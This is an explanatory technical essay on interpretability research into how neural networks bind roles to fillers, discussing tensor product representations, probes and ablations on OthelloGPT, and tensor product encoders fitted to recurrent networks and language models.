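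Whether red has a direction is a matter of degree that depends on how similar the role vectors are. In the running example, the average of the write directions for red-X and red-Y is red ⊗ (0.8, 0.4), which points the same way as the direction that counts red things. Its cosine with each write direction is about 0.89, so it accounts for 80% of the squared length of either. More generally, if n role vectors all have length 1 and every pair has dot product c, the average direction accounts for (1 + (n − 1)c)/n of the squared length of each write direction. This share is 91% for ten entities with c = 0.9, and 10% for ten with perpendicular role vectors. A network with very similar role vectors would therefore have something close to one red direction, and its bindings would depend on the small part of each write direction left over.

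### An objection to multiplying at all

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, reject multiplication as a way of binding. They require a role and its argument to stay independent, so that "fuzzy" means the same thing whatever it describes. A fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin should then be similar because both are fuzzy. In two behavioural experiments, people judged arguments that shared a role to be similar, even arguments such as cacti and penguins that they judged dissimilar in isolation. Tensor products failed to reproduce this in Martin and Doumas's simulation, because the similarity of fuzzy(cactus) to fuzzy(penguin) depended on the similarity of cacti to penguins, which was close to zero.

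A short identity explains the result. The cell in row i and column j of f ⊗ r is fᵢrⱼ, and the same cell of g ⊗ s is gᵢsⱼ, so the dot product of the two tables separates into two factors:

(f ⊗ r)·(g ⊗ s) = (f·g)(r·s)

The similarity of two bindings is the similarity of their fillers times the similarity of their roles. Both phrases have fuzzy as the role, so the role similarity is 1 (for a vector of length 1), and the bindings are as similar as cactus and penguin. Sharing a role therefore can't make two bindings more similar than their fillers are.

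With addition, by contrast, a shared property makes two phrases more similar. If fuzzy, cactus and penguin are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then (fuzzy + cactus)·(fuzzy + penguin) = 1. Both sums have length √2, so the cosine between them is 0.5. But addition leaves the ambiguity that binding is meant to resolve.

Defenders of the tensor product can reply that later layers don't have to compare whole tables. Unbinding with the vector for fuzzy recovers exactly cactus from one phrase and penguin from the other, and unbinding with the vector for cactus recovers fuzzy. If the noun vectors are linearly independent, a probe built like the count of red things gives 1 for both phrases, so a linear readout can detect that something is fuzzy.

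I think this reply answers the charge that binding destroys the independence of role and filler, but part of the objection remains. Some learners generalise according to the similarity of whole activations. A linear probe trained from zero weights is one, because training only adds multiples of the training examples to its weights. If fuzzy(cactus) is the only fuzzy thing among those examples, the probe's output for fuzzy(penguin) will be close to zero, even though the activation contains the information that the penguin is fuzzy. Martin and Doumas have identified a real drawback of multiplication, although their evidence that minds avoid it comes from people, not trained networks.

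The identity holds for the tables, but a researcher measures W vec(f ⊗ r), and W may have changed the angles. If W stretched the (1, 0.5) part of each row tenfold, red-X and red-Y would have a cosine of about 0.995 instead of 0.6, although the table and its bindings would be the same. The role vectors also aren't unique. Lee and colleagues point out in their Othello paper that one can transform the role or filler vectors and undo the change in the linear map, with no effect on the output. We could equally describe our example with the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a different W. A raw cosine between a red-X and a red-Y direction is therefore rather weak evidence by itself, and a pattern of cosines that repeats from colour to colour is better evidence.

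### Four codes and five tests

The table compares the tensor product with a plain sum of concept vectors, an atomic pair code, and a code with binding tags. "Role overlap" means the dot product of the two role vectors.

| Test | Plain sum | Atomic pairs | Tensor product | Binding tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red probe trained on scenes with only X, tried on Y | Transfers fully | Does not transfer | Transfers in proportion to the role overlap | Transfers, but detects only that red is present |
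| Predicting a pair missing from the data | Succeeds, but without saying whose colour it is | Fails | Succeeds if the code is compressed | Succeeds with a quadratic readout |
| Rank of the table of red-probe weights, with one row per entity | 1 | Up to the number of entities | At most the number of role dimensions | 1, since every row detects only presence |
| Cosine of red-X and red-Y | 1 | Unconstrained | The role overlap, for every colour | Changes with the tags |
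| Dimensions to remove for red to disappear everywhere | 1 | One per entity | One per independent role | One per tag dimension |

The entries for atomic pairs hold if the pair vectors are linearly independent and have no special relation to each other. The cosine for the tensor product holds if W preserves angles.

Probe transfer is the easiest of these tests to run but also the easiest to misread, because the same code can show good transfer or none depending on the training scenes. If the scenes contain only X, the smallest weights that separate red from blue point along (red − blue) ⊗ X. For simplicity, take a probe that uses only the red row, with weights red ⊗ (1, 0). It outputs 1 for a red X and 0 for a blue X. It outputs 0.6 for a red Y, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so it seems to transfer. Now suppose the training scenes also contain Y, with a colour that varies independently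 of X's. To stay accurate, a probe that uses only the red row must cancel Y's contribution, so its weights become red ⊗ (1, −0.75). Its output for a lone red Y is then exactly 0, so it does not transfer.

So a probe that reads X's colour accurately but fails on Y is no evidence against shared structure. The tensor product predicts that probes for different entities will have different weights, but that each can be built in the same way from a colour vector and the entity's unbinding vector. A researcher could learn the colour vectors from other entities, estimate Y's unbinding vector from scenes in which Y is blue or green, and then construct a red probe for Y without any examples of a red Y.

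Rank has a similar limitation. It is the number of linearly independent rows in a table of the red probes' weights, with one row per entity. For X and Y alone, the rank is 2 under both the tensor product and the atomic code. Rank can distinguish the two codes only if there are more entities than role dimensions. Even then, a low rank for red doesn't establish a tensor product, since the network might keep its red directions in one small subspace and its blue directions in another, arranged quite differently. Under the tensor product, if the write direction for red-Z is a weighted sum of those for red-X and red-Y, the same weights must give blue-Z from blue-X and blue-Y.

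When a network uses binding tags, linear tests mostly give the same results as they would for a plain sum, because a linear probe can't track tags that change from scene to scene. Wattenberg and Viégas warn about this case in particular. Different tags only need to stay far apart, so a sparse autoencoder or an ordinary probe may find no useful signal in them. A researcher who used only linear tools could conclude that a network with working bindings has none.

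### What an ablation leaves behind

Ablation is complicated too, because a tensor product code has several reasonable directions to remove, and removing them has different effects. Each cell in the table below gives the output of the original probe for "X is red", followed by the output of the probe for "Y is red".

| What the researcher removes | Only X is red | Only Y is red | Both are red |
|---|---|---|---|
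| Nothing | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The read direction for "X is red" | 0, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1.6 |
| The write direction for "X is red" | 0, 0 | −0.6, 1 | −0.6, 1 |
| The count direction for red | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Both dimensions of the red row | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The read direction, red ⊗ (1, −0.75), becomes red ⊗ (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. When only X is red, the red row is (1, 0), and its dot product with (0.8, −0.6) is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.64, −0.48) from the row leaves (0.36, 0.48).

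The ablation looks completely successful if we check only the probe for "X is red", which now gives 0 in every scene, but it leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times Y's role vector. The probe for "Y is red" therefore gives 0.6, a false positive at a threshold of 0.5. If both role vectors have length 1, the size of this trace is always their dot product, so it disappears when they are perpendicular. A nonlinear readout could also still recover X's colour, because the red row is different in all four cases. It is 0 if neither entity is red, 0.6 times Y's role vector if only X is, 1 times if only Y is, and 1.6 times if both are.

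Removing the write direction, red ⊗ (1, 0), does what the researcher wanted. X's redness no longer affects the red row, and the probe for Y stays correct in every scene. The probe for X gives −0.6 whenever Y is red, because it still subtracts Y's expected contribution, part of which the ablation has removed. But that output depends only on Y's colour. To erase one binding from this code, a researcher should remove the direction the network writes rather than the one the best probe reads.

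Someone who believes red has a single direction would naturally ablate the count direction, red ⊗ (1, 0.5). When only X is red, this changes the red row from (1, 0) to (0.2, −0.4), and the probes then give 0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y. When only Y is red, the signs are reversed. The readout for the number of red things is now 0 in every scene, and no linear readout of the red row can detect whether red is present. But when only one entity is red, the difference between the two probes is still 1 or −1, as it was before the ablation, and its sign still shows which entity is red.

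The ablation removes 80% of the squared length of red-X and destroys the best general detector of red, but a model could still answer "Which one is red?" correctly. A tensor product predicts this result when someone removes one of its two red dimensions, so the result doesn't show that the model encodes red nonlinearly or has a backup copy elsewhere.

The opposite ablation removes the difference between X and Y, which in our example is proportional to (1, −2) and so perpendicular to (1, 0.5). Removing red ⊗ (1, −2) turns the red row into (0.8, 0.4) whether X or Y is red. If the researcher also removes blue ⊗ (1, −2), the representation becomes a plain sum, in which the scenes "X red, Y blue" and "X blue, Y red" are identical but the count of each colour is still correct. If a network binds in this way, this ablation should therefore remove its bindings but keep its colours, while the other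 should remove its red detector but keep its bindings.

To remove red everywhere, the researcher has to remove both red ⊗ (1, 0) and red ⊗ (0, 1), the whole red row. A third entity adds another dimension to remove only if its role vector points out of the plane of the first two. So as the number of entities grows, the number of dimensions to remove levels off at the size of the role space. Under an atomic pair code, it keeps rising with every new entity until it reaches the size of the activation.

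Removing the red row disables the original red probes, but it doesn't erase the information if every entity in the data is either red or blue. A new probe could still infer that X is red from X's absence in the blue row. With only two colours, it is better to remove red − blue, again with one dimension per independent role, because this contrast is the only part of the table that changes with the entities' colours.

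### When a good fit is empty

Even an excellent fit of the formula W vec(Σ f ⊗ r) + b to a network's activations may not be evidence for a tensor product if the vectors are long enough.

W can send the four pair tables of two colours and two entities to any four vectors, and the same holds for more pairs if the role and filler vectors are long enough. With ten linearly independent role vectors and ten linearly independent filler vectors, for example, W can send the hundred pairs to any hundred vectors, so the formula can reproduce any atomic pair code exactly. Smolensky presented this generality as a virtue, because fully localised versions of his scheme reduce to earlier connectionist codes, but it also makes it harder to test the scheme against those codes.

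Lee and colleagues ran into this problem in their Othello work. The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so ordinary linear probes use 192 directions. A tensor product probe with 64 role entries and only two filler entries can reproduce all of the linear probes' classifications. Two are enough because choosing among three states depends only on the differences between their scores, and three scores have two independent differences. Because such a probe just rewrites the linear probes in another form, Lee and colleagues base most of their analysis on a version with 52 role entries, in which the 64 squares can't all have linearly independent role vectors.

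Zhang and McCoy's sentence experiments use role vectors with four entries for three grammatical slots, and filler vectors with 128 or 256 entries for 82 words. Vectors of this size can fit any assignment of directions to word-role pairs. Their main test uses new sentences, but the pairs in those sentences may already occur in the training set. For example, a sentence about a linguist helping a chef may be new even though "linguist as subject" and "chef as object" both occur in training. An atomic pair code would predict the activation for that sentence as well as multilinear binding would. A good fit on such sentences therefore supports additivity over pairs.

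Zhang and McCoy construct probes that reuse one set of word vectors for subjects and objects, and they take the probes' accuracy as a sign that different linear probes may draw on shared filler representations. The same reservation applies to this inference. When W can map each pair to any vector, the formula can use the same word vectors for both slots even if the network's representations of subjects and objects have nothing in common.

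Compression removes this freedom. Suppose three colours share two dimensions, with red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1) and green = (−0.6, 0.8). Then green is −0.6 red + 0.8 blue, so a green X must contribute −0.6 times what a red X contributes to the activation, plus 0.8 times what a blue X contributes. The same coefficients must hold for Y, so a researcher can estimate them from X and use them to predict the contribution of a green Y without recording one. In an atomic pair code, a green Y could contribute any vector.

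Whether unbinding stays exact depends on which side of the product is compressed. When the colours are compressed into a plane, unbinding returns a single point because each entity has only one colour, and red, blue and green are easy to tell apart there. Putting more entities than dimensions into the role space also makes the claim testable, but exact unbinding is then no longer possible for scenes with arbitrary combinations of entities.

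The problem also affects a test that Wattenberg and Viégas propose for echo features. They suggest that a single linear transformation pairing up enough redundant features would be strong evidence that the features are copies of one another. But a linear map can send any linearly independent vectors to any targets. With fifty colours and activations of a thousand entries, some matrix would almost certainly map red-X to red-Y, blue-X to blue-Y and so on, even if the network had learned all hundred directions separately. The evidence is strong only if a map fitted to some of the pairs also maps the remaining features to their partners.

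Testing on unseen pairs is the other solution, and it can work even with long vectors. Zhang and McCoy also ran this test. For number sequences, they withheld one number at each of the six positions. For sentences, they withheld seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects. Their reconstructions largely carried over to the missing pairs. With vectors that long, the formula alone doesn't guarantee this result, because the data don't constrain where W sends a missing pair. The fitting procedure must have picked up some regularity shared by the pairs it was given. However, they withheld the pairs only from the fit, and the number-sequence networks had already trained on all of them, so the test measures how regularly a network arranges pairs it was trained on, not whether it can bind new ones.

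## Probing a game-playing model whose bindings are known

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Each square is empty, black or white, so the squares are roles and their states are fillers. The moves determine the whole board, so researchers can check a probe against the true binding for all 64 squares at every step, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

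In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 entries, only to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of the squares played. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another network, trained only on games that avoided one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

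### Linear after a change of labels

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on a network with random weights. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly, which made OthelloGPT look like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

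Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Because OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, they labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. In their runs, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy on the old labels. The best linear probe on the new labels reached 99.6%, slightly better than the nonlinear probe's 98.7% on the old ones.

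The earlier proof about "the same colour" explains why the labels matter so much. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. "Black" is therefore true when two other facts match. If ownership and turn each add their own vector to the activation, no linear probe can read "black" from the sum but a nonlinear probe can, which is why the old labels made a linear code look nonlinear.

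The linear probe's 99% accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because much of the board can be inferred from the list of moves alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a baseline that records which player placed each disc but ignores all flips. On the black-and-white labels, it gets 80% of squares right, which is more than the linear probe does. On the current-player labels, the baseline gets 81% and the linear probe 99%. Garg calculates that the probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the activations must also contain the effects of flips. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

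These linear probes have 192 directions, which fits the slot-by-slot reading. "The current player has a disc on C4" has a direction, and so does the same statement about any other square, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether those 64 directions have anything in common. OthelloGPT also has little need to share structure between them. Two score differences per square are enough, so an atomic pair code for the whole board needs only 128 directions, which fit easily in an activation with 512 entries.

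### A probe made of squares and colours

The TPR probe of Lee and colleagues replaces the 192 separate directions with parts that squares and colours share. They count "empty" as a colour, along with "current player" and "opponent". In the version they analyse most, the probe classifies a square as follows:

1. It multiplies the activation h by a learned matrix and arranges the result as a table M(h) with 52 rows and 2 columns.
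2. It takes a learned vector r for the square, with 52 entries, and a learned vector f for each colour, with 2 entries.
3. For each colour it computes the score rᵀM(h)f. That is, it multiplies every cell of the table by the matching entries of r and f, and adds up the results.
4. It picks the colour with the highest score.

The score is bilinear in the square and colour vectors. For a fixed square and colour, it is linear in h, so the TPR probe gives an ordinary probe direction for every square-colour pair. The probe builds all 192 directions from 64 square vectors, three colour vectors and one matrix.

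The square vectors here act as unbinding vectors. M(h) is a table for the whole board, and multiplying it by a square's vector r extracts that square's contents. Because these vectors are used to read a square's state, they may be quite different from any vectors the network uses to write it.

Lee and colleagues also trained a three-way version, in which a square has no vector of its own. The table gains a third dimension, and the score multiplies each cell by an entry from a row vector, an entry from a column vector and an entry from a colour vector. With eight entries for rows, eight for columns and two for colours, the table has 128 cells, which is enough to reproduce any set of linear classifiers for the board. In a probe of this size, the eight row vectors were almost perpendicular to each other, as were the eight column vectors, because training had given each row and column its own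 axis. With fewer than eight entries, the vectors could not all be perpendicular.

The 52-by-2 TPR probe is 99% accurate, like the separate linear probes, but has fewer parameters. The linear probes have 192 × 512 = 98,304 weights, while the TPR probe has 56,582, with 53,248 in the matrix, 3,328 in the square vectors and 6 in the colour vectors. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) retrained both kinds of probe on 20,000 games and got accuracies of 99.20% for the TPR probe and 99.37% for the linear one. On a 64-square board, the TPR probe makes about 0.51 mistakes on average and the linear one about 0.40.

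Lee and colleagues also recovered the linear probes from the TPR probe. When the square vectors had 64 entries, the directions implied by the TPR probe matched those of independently trained linear probes almost perfectly, but at that size the match is an example of the empty fit discussed above. With 56 entries, the cosines were still high. Some agreement is expected, though, because both probes learn from the same activations and labels, and two accurate linear readouts of the same facts will often have similar weights.

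### How much of the compression is shared structure?

Each of the 64 square vectors has only 52 entries, so at least 12 of them must be weighted sums of the others. The same weights must also relate the directions implied for each colour. An atomic pair code needn't satisfy this constraint.

The probe might also succeed simply because the 192 linear directions lie close to a smaller subspace. Lee and colleagues tested this with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation to a matrix at a given rank. At rank 80, the approximation has about as many parameters as the TPR probe but is only 85% accurate. It reaches 99% at rank 120, with 50% more parameters than the TPR probe. Lee and colleagues conclude that the TPR probe has learned structure beyond low rank.

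The following objections suggest that the SVD comparison overstates the role of shared structure. They come mostly from counting dimensions and are not Lee and colleagues' own.

| Readout | Directions it can use | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, three scores per square | 192 | 98,304 | 99% |
| The same probes, stored as two differences per square | 128 | 65,536 | 99% |
| SVD truncated to rank 120 | 120 | 84,480 | 99% |
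| TPR probe, 52 by 2 | 104 | 56,582 | 99% |
| SVD truncated to rank 80 | 80 | 56,320 | 85% |

A 52-by-2 table has 104 cells, so the TPR probe can use up to 104 independent directions of the activation, while the SVD with the same number of parameters can use only 80. The linear probes also have more parameters than they need, because they store three scores per square when two differences are enough. The TPR probe has 42% fewer parameters than these linear probes, but only 14% fewer than the two-difference version in the second row.

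Most of that saving doesn't depend on sharing square vectors between colours. One readout could distinguish occupied squares from empty ones, and another the current player's pieces from the opponent's, each with its own 52-entry square vectors. Together they would have 59,904 parameters, about 3,300 more than the TPR probe, and would assume no relation between the two distinctions. If they were no more accurate than the TPR probe, that would provide some evidence for shared square vectors, which the SVD comparison can't do.

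The two methods were also trained differently. Lee and colleagues truncated the linear probes after training, so the remaining weights could not adjust. SVD keeps the parts of a matrix that contribute most to its size, which may not be those that matter most for accuracy. The TPR probe, in contrast, learned all its weights under its limit. A fairer comparison would train the linear probe under a rank limit too. If that probe stored two differences per square, it could have rank 88 for the same number of parameters.

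In one control, Lee and colleagues drew a random 512-dimensional vector for each of the 192 square-colour pairs and encoded every board as the sum of its 64 vectors, which is an atomic pair code by construction. A TPR probe trained on these artificial activations also reached 99% accuracy, so the accuracy of a TPR probe on OthelloGPT is hardly evidence against an atomic code.

A compressed probe can read a code that has no shared structure. An exact fit under compression would be informative, but a classifier only has to give the right colour the highest score. Suppose for simplicity that each square is either +1 or −1, independently of the others, and that every square contributes along its own perpendicular direction. A readout that compresses 64 squares into 52 dimensions can keep each square's own state with a weight of 52/64, or about 0.81. The other 63 squares add noise with a standard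 deviation of about 0.39. The readout is wrong only if this noise exceeds 0.81 in the wrong direction, which happens about 2% of the time. Real boards are more predictable than this, which should make the readout's task easier.

Decoders in language models call for similar caution. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) studies linear maps that decode facts about a subject, with one map for each relation. A collection of these maps can be compressed into a simple three-way tensor network with little loss of accuracy. By applying each map to the subjects of the other relations, the paper shows that the maps compress well because they repeatedly pick out the same broad properties rather than distinct relations.

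### The layout of the square vectors

The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence, because here OthelloGPT differs from the controls. For each square, Lee and colleagues took as many of the nearest 52-entry vectors as the square has neighbours on the board. About 60% of these belonged to true neighbours, and most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. Unrelated squares were much more common in both controls, which were the random code and a TPR probe trained on boards whose squares had independent random colours. Most of those boards could never arise in a game.

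They also measured how well the distance between two squares predicts the cosine between their vectors. They grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they are, then predicted each pair's cosine from its group's average. The predictions explained 54% of the variance for OthelloGPT (an R² of 0.54), 24% for the random code and 3% for the boards with random colours. Real games with random vectors thus produce some of the layout, presumably because nearby squares tend to have related colours, but the layout is considerably stronger in OthelloGPT's activations.

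This layout's implications for binding are less clear. Li and colleagues had already found a rough grid when they plotted the weights of ordinary linear probes, so a board-like arrangement doesn't require a tensor product. A tensor product requires the arrangement to be the same for every colour. A TPR probe can't test that because it has only one set of square vectors, but the linear probes can. If their directions for "occupied" and for "current player rather than opponent" had the same pattern of cosines between squares, that would be much better evidence of shared structure than the layout alone.

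The cosines also depend partly on how the probe was trained, because the square and colour vectors aren't unique. When Cao and colleagues retrained their TPR probe from different random starting points, an angle between colour vectors changed from 131.3 to 104.5 degrees while the accuracy stayed the same. They therefore analysed differences between scores, which don't have this problem. Comparing OthelloGPT with controls that use the same kind of probe is still fair, but the value of 0.54 has no meaning independent of the training procedure.

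The square vectors in a TPR probe are also used to read information from the network's activations, not to write it. In the earlier two-entity example, role vectors with a cosine of 0.6 had unbinding vectors with a cosine of −0.6. Similar square vectors therefore don't establish that the network writes to neighbouring squares along similar directions.

### Editing the board

A probe can read information that the network never uses. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a single-layer Othello model whose representation of the board was linearly readable but had no causal effect on its choice of moves. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer did use its linear board representation, much as the full OthelloGPT does.

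Li and colleagues introduced the usual test for this. The researcher picks a position and one square, then edits the activations so that the probe outputs a different state for that square. The researcher compares the network's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the changed board, and counts every missing or extra move as an error. Without an edit, there are about 2.7 errors per case. Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.12 by editing the activations at several layers along the gradient of their nonlinear probe.

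Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one vector per layer, the linear probe's direction for the new state. Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they removed a disc. The edits also worked late in the game, when the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where a probe can read the whole board.

Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,000 samples, using edits based on linear probes and edits based on the TPR probe. Both brought the errors close to zero. This shows that the TPR probe's directions affect the network's moves as they should, but it can't distinguish 192 unrelated directions from a tensor product. For a given square and colour, the TPR probe's score rises fastest along its implied direction, which nearly matches the linear probe's direction. The two edits therefore add nearly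 the same vector and must produce nearly the same moves.

The success of the linear edits does suggest that the squares barely interfere with each other. Nanda and colleagues added read directions, which can be a poor choice when role vectors overlap. In the two-entity example, adding the read direction for "X is red" lowers the score for "Y is red" by 0.6 for every unit by which it raises X's. Side effects of that size on other squares would probably have made the edits fail by changing which moves the network treated as legal. An atomic pair code would explain the lack of interference just as well as a tensor product with nearly perpendicular roles.

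Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT performs tensor products or that it has separate subspaces for squares and colours. They leave the relation between their factors and the network's mechanisms to future work.

An edit could test the tensor product more strictly by using a direction that only the tensor product predicts. For example, a researcher could hide who owns the discs on ten squares and, for those squares, train the TPR probe only to tell occupied from empty. As long as the square vectors have fewer entries than there are remaining squares, this would determine the ten squares' vectors without ownership labels for those squares, and the probe would then imply their ownership directions. If adding those directions changed the discs' owners and left the other squares alone, 192 unrelated directions could not explain the result. A similar test could use the network's record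 of which discs have just flipped, which Nanda and colleagues could also read linearly and edit. In a tensor product, the weighted sums that relate the squares' colour directions should also relate their "just flipped" directions.

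## Rebuilding hidden states from roles and fillers

The Othello probes read a board out of a network's activations, but they don't show whether the network represents the board as a sum of tensor products. To test this, researchers can start from the roles and fillers in the input, calculate the activation that a tensor product code would produce, and compare it with the real one. This test is harder in one respect, because the reconstruction has to account for the whole activation, whereas a probe can succeed by finding a small part of it.

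### Replacing a network's encoder

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary in a vector called the hidden state. In the networks they studied, an encoder turns the whole sequence into one hidden state, and a decoder produces the output from that state alone. The method has four steps:

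1. The researcher chooses a role scheme, such as "first, second, third", and lists the role-filler pairs in each input.
2. A small model gives each role and each filler a vector, sums their tensor products and applies a linear map to the resulting table.
3. Training adjusts the vectors and the map until the output is as close as possible to the hidden state of the original network, which stays frozen.
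4. The researcher feeds the output to the original decoder, without further training, and counts how often the decoder still gives the right answer. This is the substitution accuracy.

The 2018 paper calls the small model a tensor product decomposition network, and later papers call it a tensor product encoder.

The first networks had to repeat sequences of up to six digits. For a network that read from left to right, the best role scheme counted each digit's position from both ends and gave a substitution accuracy of over 99%. Counting only from the left gave 87%, and counting only from the right gave 11%. For a network that processed the digits along a tree, only roles based on tree positions worked. No scheme worked for a network that read in both directions, but that network repeated only 83% of sequences correctly to begin with.

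McCoy and colleagues then tested four models that encode ordinary English sentences, and included a "bag of words" scheme that gives all words the same role. If every role is the same vector r, the table is (Σ f) ⊗ r, which amounts to a sum of word vectors with no binding. For two of the models, the bag of words fitted almost as well as the structured schemes. With errors scaled so that fitting random vectors gives 1, its error was 0.19 for InferSent, against 0.16 for the best scheme, and 0.45 for Skip-thought, against 0.42. The gap was larger for the two models that process sentences along a tree (0.27 against 0.17, and 0.25 against 0.18).

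The researchers also trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors and checked whether they gave the same answers for the reconstructed ones. For sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, the bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. It did worse on entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a tree-based model, the answers agreed 76% of the time with tree roles and 58% with the bag of words. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that these models store a bag of words plus some incomplete structural information.

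This is weak evidence that the models lacked bindings. Ordinary sentences differ mainly in which words they contain, and two sentences rarely contain the same words in different roles. A code could therefore have working bindings that account for very little of its variance. Classifying sentiment also hardly requires bindings.

### Number sequences and sentences

Zhang and McCoy tested recurrent networks on two tasks in which order is essential: copying and reversing sequences of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of twenty. For each task, they trained a simple recurrent network and two gated ones, a GRU and an LSTM. (Gates are learned multipliers that control how much of the old state a network keeps.) All six networks were perfectly accurate on new sequences. The tensor product encoders had an average substitution accuracy of 99.97% and explained 94% of the variance in the hidden states.

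This is evidence for additivity. There are 64 million possible sequences but only 120 number-position pairs, and an additive code has to build every hidden state from 120 vectors, one for each pair. A recurrent network could easily have stored "7 in third place" differently depending on the number in second place. If that difference had affected the decoder's output, the substitution would have failed.

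The two measures can give different results, though. For the simple network that reversed sequences, the encoder explained only 83% of the variance but had a substitution accuracy of 100%, so the decoder evidently worked without the other 17%.

The sentence experiments used the template "the linguist will see the chef". For three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for tasks such as search, the encoders explained 90% to 94% of the variance. For three language models, Zhang and McCoy reconstructed the final-layer activation at the full stop, and the encoders explained 74% of the variance for GPT-OSS-20B, 71% for Qwen3-8B and 64% for OLMo-2-13B. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models scored lower because they were not trained to represent sentences at the full stop.

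A low R² is more informative here than for ordinary text. Every sentence has the same template, so the activation depends only on the subject, the verb and the object. If each contributed a fixed vector, a large enough encoder could explain all the variance. The unexplained 26% to 36% must therefore come from imperfect training of the encoder or from words that affect one another's contributions. The second would depart from the sum claim, even with word-role pairs as the concepts. Zhang and McCoy did not measure substitution accuracy for the sentences, so it is unclear how much the models rely on the unexplained part.

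The same encoders explain why vector analogies work. Changing the second number from 1 to 5 should change the hidden state by W vec((5 − 1) ⊗ second), where 5 and 1 stand for their filler vectors, because all the other terms cancel. For the recurrent networks, ordinary analogies picked out the right sequence 99.2% of the time. But this cancellation follows from additivity alone, so an atomic pair code would produce it too.

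### One filler table, many probes

Zhang and McCoy also construct a linear probe for each role from the encoder, without any further training. As described earlier, the probe recovers the table, unbinds the chosen role and compares the result with every filler. With E for the table Σ f ⊗ r and W⁺ for the approximate inverse of W, the first step is

W⁺(h − b) ≈ vec(E)

If vec stacks the columns of the table on top of each other, unbinding with the vector uⱼ for role j is

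E uⱼ = (uⱼᵀ ⊗ I) vec(E)

where uⱼᵀ ⊗ I is a row of identity matrices, each multiplied by one entry of uⱼ. Multiplying the result by F, a matrix with one filler vector per row, gives the scores:

F (uⱼᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺ (h − b)

Only uⱼ depends on the role.

The two-entity example shows how different the resulting probes can look. The unbinding vectors were (1, −0.75) for X and (0, 1.25) for Y. If the activation is the stacked table, the probes have these weights:

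| Score | Column 1, red | Column 1, blue | Column 2, red | Column 2, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is red | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| X is blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Y is red | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Y is blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

All four probes come from one red vector, one blue vector and two unbinding vectors. A researcher who trained the probes separately would get four lists of weights, with no indication that they come from these shared vectors.

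The constructed probes were usually close in accuracy to trained ones. For EmbeddingGemma, one of the embedding models, their accuracies differed by less than 0.2 percentage points for subjects, verbs and objects. The largest gap among the sentence probes was for subjects in ModernBERT, where the trained probe was 99.3% accurate and the constructed one 89.6%. These accuracies confirm that the vectors contain bindings, because a plain sum couldn't distinguish the subject from the object.

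Zhang and McCoy built sparse autoencoders in a similar way, with one feature for each of the 159 word-role pairs. The features detected their pairs well. In every model, a feature had at least a 94% chance of being more active on a sentence that contained its pair than on one that didn't. The autoencoders also explained 96% of the variance on average, but this is weak evidence about roles and fillers. An autoencoder receives the real activation and can adjust the strength of each feature to match it, whereas a tensor product encoder receives only the three words. This is presumably why the autoencoder for OLMo-2-13B explained 98% of the variance, while the tensor product encoder it was built from explained 64%.

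### Editing a single binding

To test whether language models use these bindings, Zhang and McCoy applied activation patching, which means running a model on two prompts and copying the activation at one token and layer from one run into the other. One prompt began "the linguist will see the student" and the other "the actor will see the student". Both ended with "the student will be seen by the", which the model had to complete. If the copied activation carries the identity of the subject, the model should switch from one answer to the other.

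Zhang and McCoy replaced the copied activation with a calculated one. They trained an encoder for each layer, took the real activation h from the linguist prompt, and computed

h − W vec((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

as a substitute for the activation from the actor prompt. They compared its effects with those of ordinary patching at every layer and token. The correlation was above 0.999 in all three language models.

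This close agreement is surprising because the encoders explain only about 70% of the variance at the full stop. One reason may be that the edit changes only the subject's contribution and keeps the rest of the real activation, including most of what the encoders fail to predict.

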